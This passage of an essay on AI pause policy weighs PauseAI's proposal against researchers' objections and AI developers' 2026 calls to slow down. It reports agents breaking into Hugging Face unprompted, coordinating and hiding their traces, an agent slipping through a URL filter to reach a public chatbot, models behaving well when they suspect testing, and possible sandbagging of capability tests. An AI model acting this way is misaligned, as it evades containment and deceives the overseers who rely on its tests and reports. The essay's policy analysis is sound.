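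PauseAI shares the first worry. Training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, and PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. Tracking large chip clusters would then achieve little. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. These limits are much more intrusive than a rule for a few large companies, and a decade-long pause might well depend on them.

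### What would end the pause?

Barten and Meindertsma set a very high bar. Researchers must first have "decisively solved" technical alignment, and people must have dealt with disagreements about values and with unforeseen side effects. Speaking for himself in 2024, Meindertsma asked for AI that is provably safe, or at one point just safe enough, and for agreement on who will own it and whose wishes it will carry out. PauseAI asks for guaranteed safety and democratic control.

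Democratic control is a separate demand from buying researchers time. Even if alignment researchers succeeded completely, the pause would continue until governments had settled who controls the resulting AI. PauseAI (2026) went further that April and proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman AI, including the instructions and values people give it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a safe superintelligence that obeys one government could still be terrible for everyone else, but it makes the pause harder to end.

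PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 versions both say that alignment may be unsolvable, and that if it is, nobody should ever train such systems. This follows from the rest of the argument, but it would turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. People might not know which of the two they were living under, because decades without a solution could mean that the problem is impossible or only that it is very hard.

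Greenberg said that the founder of an AI company might find the proposal frustratingly vague because it gives the company no clear way out of the pause. Meindertsma admitted it was vague but said that politicians can always end a pause. However, a vague condition makes a pause harder to reverse, because no company can show that it has met the standard if nobody can say what counts as safe. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* accepts the need for clear conditions and suggests resuming once provably safe AI becomes possible. This would give companies a goal, if such AI can be built.

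### OpenAI's halts in 2026

PauseAI doesn't expect any single company to pause, because whoever builds the next powerful model stands to make a lot of money. But OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in. On August 18, OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

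The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent meant to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, without internet access.

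These halts show that a company can stop frontier training at short notice and use the time well, but they fall far short of what Meindertsma wants. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and in September it only had to fix and test its containment, which improves control but not alignment. The halts also did not bind anyone else. After the first one, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

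Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that both companies' leaders have nevertheless called for a slowdown. OpenAI's *AI policy window* says the company will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. This is roughly what one would expect from Meindertsma's account of market pressure, since a company loses much less by stopping if its rivals must stop too. Governments would have to force those rivals to stop, but in the week of the second halt President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

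## How have alignment researchers answered?

Nora Belrose, David Manheim, Holden Karnofsky and the other researchers who have argued over a pause were addressing the general case for one, which many other people make, rather than replying to Meindertsma. PauseAI comes up by name in two places. Belrose's 2023 essay against a pause criticises its proposal on one point, computer hardware, and an online discussion from around early 2025 was about why so many people who want a pause don't support the organisation.

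### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Belrose thinks a pause would damage the alignment research it is meant to help. Almost nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, correct it and check it again. Under the pause proposed in 2023, researchers could have done this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. In terms of the pause model above, she expects a low r.

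Belrose cites alignment research before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as her evidence. Researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work did very little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the field at the time, has since said that its efforts failed. She expects a pause to bring back the same conditions.

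A commenter on the essay pointed out that the failure of the old approach doesn't show that the new one will work. If alignment is very hard, both could fail. The comparison is also weak because researchers before GPT-3 had no general models, whereas a pause would leave them with all the existing ones. This second objection was reasonable in 2023 and is much stronger now, because researchers have plenty of misbehaviour to study. The models of 2026 have broken into real companies and often suspect that they are being tested.

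Today's models can also do some of the alignment research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, it suggests that alignment research could move fairly quickly during a pause.

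Belrose's argument is strongest for superhuman models, which don't exist yet. If they fail in ways that weaker models never do, researchers can't learn about those failures by studying weaker models. But somebody would then have to build a superhuman model to find out how it fails, and Meindertsma worries about that first try.

Her further reason for optimism is what she calls the white box argument. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with the individual connections in a child's brain. Training uses this access to nudge each number in whatever direction improves performance. Belrose argues that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan does nothing to improve the model's score. The game-playing program that ran past its coin shows the limits of this argument, since its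 designers had the same access and training still left the wrong goal in place.

### Would a pause backfire in other ways?

Belrose also fears that capabilities would jump when a pause ended. If governments stopped large training runs but chip performance for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and researchers would have very little time to notice and correct mistakes. Lifting it gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage that. She notes that PauseAI's proposal left hardware research alone. PauseAI now suggests considering limits on hardware, so the objection applies less to its current proposal.

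Her remaining worry is that some countries would stop while others carried on, since she thinks a worldwide pause is very unlikely. The least cautious researchers would move to the countries that carried on, or work for them remotely. Companies that stayed would look for loopholes, and safety researchers might need government permission for their experiments. As the other countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

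Manheim, who had written for the same debate, called this a "giant straw man". Manheim wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and to commit to an international system of rules, with any early halt serving as a stopgap until that system existed. Belrose replied that calling a halt a stopgap doesn't bring about a global agreement, and that she would oppose a global pause even with such an agreement. She guessed that a successful global pause would carry a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny, compared with a 1 to 2 percent risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. Manheim thought she was conflating very different kinds of agreement, such as a treaty with inspections and a world body with its own military powers. Manheim also had trouble thinking of treaty negotiations that had backfired rather than just failed.

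Manheim's complaint is fair about PauseAI, whose proposal calls for a treaty signed by every UN member. It is less fair in general, since the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month halt only months earlier. The more important disagreement is about what governments would do if campaigners succeeded, and Belrose's pessimism about that has held up reasonably well. In 2026, one company halted while a competitor saw no need to, and the American president ruled out slowing down. Belrose's numbers are much less reliable. She offered the tyranny figure as a rough guess, and someone who thinks alignment is more likely to fail and inspections are less likely to end in dictatorship could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

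### Stop later, or slow down?

Another contributor to the 2023 debate preferred a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities or failed specified safety tests. For example, a company might have to stop once its model could do 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 percent reliability. The company could continue only after producing good evidence that the danger would not arise.

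The main advantage is that researchers would have stronger models to study when the halt began. Political support should also be broader, because "don't build it if it would be very dangerous" is easier to accept than a ban on everything above GPT-4. The halt might last longer, since people would have seen clearer evidence of danger by then. The contributor admitted such a rule is harder to explain and easier to game.

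A conditional pause depends on the tests that trigger it, and the record since then is not encouraging. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the behaviour that led to the 2026 break-ins. A trigger based on capabilities is probably safer than one based on good behaviour, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well without being any less capable. But a model could also deliberately do badly on capability tests.

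The same contributor said that becoming more pessimistic or optimistic about alignment would not change their view of pausing, because the case for a pause depends on whether it improves the odds. This seems right, and it applies directly to Meindertsma's reasoning. Someone could share all of his doubt and still reject a pause that would hardly help, or think the risk fairly small and accept a pause because it would help a lot.

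Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came closer to Meindertsma's view. He wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development now, including work on AI chips and better training methods. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies developed very advanced AI soon. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

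His pause would end once it was clear how to take one more step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another pause might begin soon after. The whole sequence could take decades. This is more practical than waiting for a proof that covers every future system, and it gives companies a clearer condition for ending the pause than Meindertsma gave Greenberg.

Karnofsky nevertheless hesitated to campaign for a pause, because he thought campaigners might get a bad version of one. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training models beyond the state of the art, even without foreign enforcement. He thought a weakly enforced executive order that the next president could cancel would be worse than nothing. He put his effort into responsible scaling policies, in which companies say in advance what would make them stop, and he expected regulation to end up stricter than these policies.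 His financial interests conflicted with his wish for a pause but fit his preference for rules that companies write themselves. Companies can also loosen such rules, as OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals shows.

A 2026 essay prompted by the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic argues for slowing AI down without stopping it. It proposes spreading the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. Governments would not have to pick the right moment to stop or restart, and workers would have more time to adapt. Critics replied that picking the right speed is just as hard, that a halt is simpler to enforce, and that governments can lift a halt if researchers turn out to need stronger models.

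The two policies are more similar than they sound, because spreading a year's progress over five years means a c of 0.2, the same leakage as in the earlier example of a pause. They differ more in how they end. The slowdown would continue until somebody built superintelligence, whether or not anyone had shown it to be safe, and Meindertsma would not accept that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has worked out a much more detailed plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and discussed it with Lawfare.

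### Is alignment going better than people feared?

Some researchers dispute this doubt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough because models learn from so much human writing that they already understand human values fairly well before anyone tries to instil them. He also thinks developers can fail many times and still recover, because progress has been very smooth and training a new model is too slow and expensive for any model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

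David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. He had expected current models to be less aligned than they are, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

These views deserve some weight, because both men know the field well and changed their minds in light of what models did. But understanding human values is different from acting on them, as Mythos 5's behaviour in the simulated attacks showed. Dalrymple's lower estimate is still a 5 percent chance of extinction. Meindertsma's threshold was 1 percent per training run, so that estimate would give him little reason to relax.

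Other researchers in the same article are more cautious about the good news. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, but says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that early oversight methods worked better than he had expected, but he still expects many of them to fail once models far exceed human ability.

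Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He puts it at 7 percent if governments cooperate and invest heavily in safety. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He reasons that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Both views are compatible with optimism about the science and with Meindertsma's pessimism about the race.

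### Researchers who share the doubt

In his June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving explained why he doubts the companies' alignment plans. The companies try to give models a good character, use AI to help supervise other AI, and monitor closely for bad behaviour. People can usually tell now whether a model's work is good. But once models exceed human level, they will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors, and no existing experiment covers that situation.

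Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, though, its good behaviour didn't carry over, and it wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that generalisation improves as models get better, but doesn't think people should rely on it. He argued about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both were at OpenAI in about 2018.

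Irving says governments should slow AI development now, or preferably should have done so already. He thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow it substantially if they agreed. He expects the economic cost to be bearable, because people have barely begun to use the models they already have. Unlike Meindertsma, he doesn't require proof before going ahead. His organisation, Resolution, would find it useful to show that one family of methods works where another fails.

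David Krueger is harsher. He spent six months helping to establish what is now the UK AI Security Institute, left in early 2024, and has since called many of the field's methods "silly" and "BS", according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* These insults are weak evidence against the methods, but Krueger has seen government safety work from the inside. He considers human extinction more likely than not unless governments change course. His remedy closely resembles Meindertsma's. He wants international limits on AI capabilities, enforceable by governments, and suggests that the most robust way to end the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

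### Why don't more of them endorse PauseAI?

Commenters in an early-2025 discussion about PauseAI gave several explanations, though a few online comments can't show how common each one is. Some objected to the details of PauseAI's proposals. Its thresholds would have stopped companies from training models like many already in use without causing harm. It also suggested requiring government approval for training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters, and one commenter said they could train a model that big themselves. Others thought PauseAI exaggerated some risks or collected every complaint about AI it could find.

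Several feared that less careful developers would take the lead if only the more careful companies, or only American ones, paused. One commenter expected a ban on private development to push frontier AI into secret military programmes, where safety researchers would have less influence. Others thought a pause was politically hopeless and that asking for one would make their more modest requests easier to dismiss. One supporter of the group's American branch admitted to feeling silly about it, because protests seem low-status next to research and policy reports.

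Defenders replied that studies generally link peaceful protest to the policy changes protesters want, and that a few weak claims on a website are unlikely to reverse this. They also thought that people who privately favour a pause make it look more extreme by keeping quiet. The argument that a slowdown was too unrealistic to mention looks weaker in hindsight, because by September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for one.

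### The developers' change of mind

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that, as late as January 2026, Amodei considered slowing down essentially impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it specified none of these.

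In a July letter quoted by Reece (2026), staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies said that society may need the option to buy time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

On September 8, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his company shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value. His warning supports Meindertsma's description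 of the race more than any particular claim about alignment.

Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Puel summarises his two reasons: AI was speeding up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, coordinating with each other and hiding their traces. Amodei feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed that development needed to slow down, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

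Amodei has come remarkably close to Meindertsma's diagnosis, but his remedy is much milder. Meindertsma wants governments to enforce a halt, while Amodei wants companies to keep training more capable models at a slower pace, and says that "progress will still seem fast". Puel notes that Anthropic was the first company to commit to steps without waiting for others, but calls the steps modest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace to an industry that profits from speed, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Meindertsma distrusts voluntary restraint because of the same incentives.

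Amodei moved closer to binding rules in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles in Amodei's second essay. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Meindertsma's test-flight comparison leaves this out, but the possibility of lowering the risk is not a reason to accept it today.

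The speed limit comes closest to what Meindertsma asks for, but it would take effect much later than he wants. In 2025 he wanted to stop AI from contributing meaningfully to AI research at all. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems.
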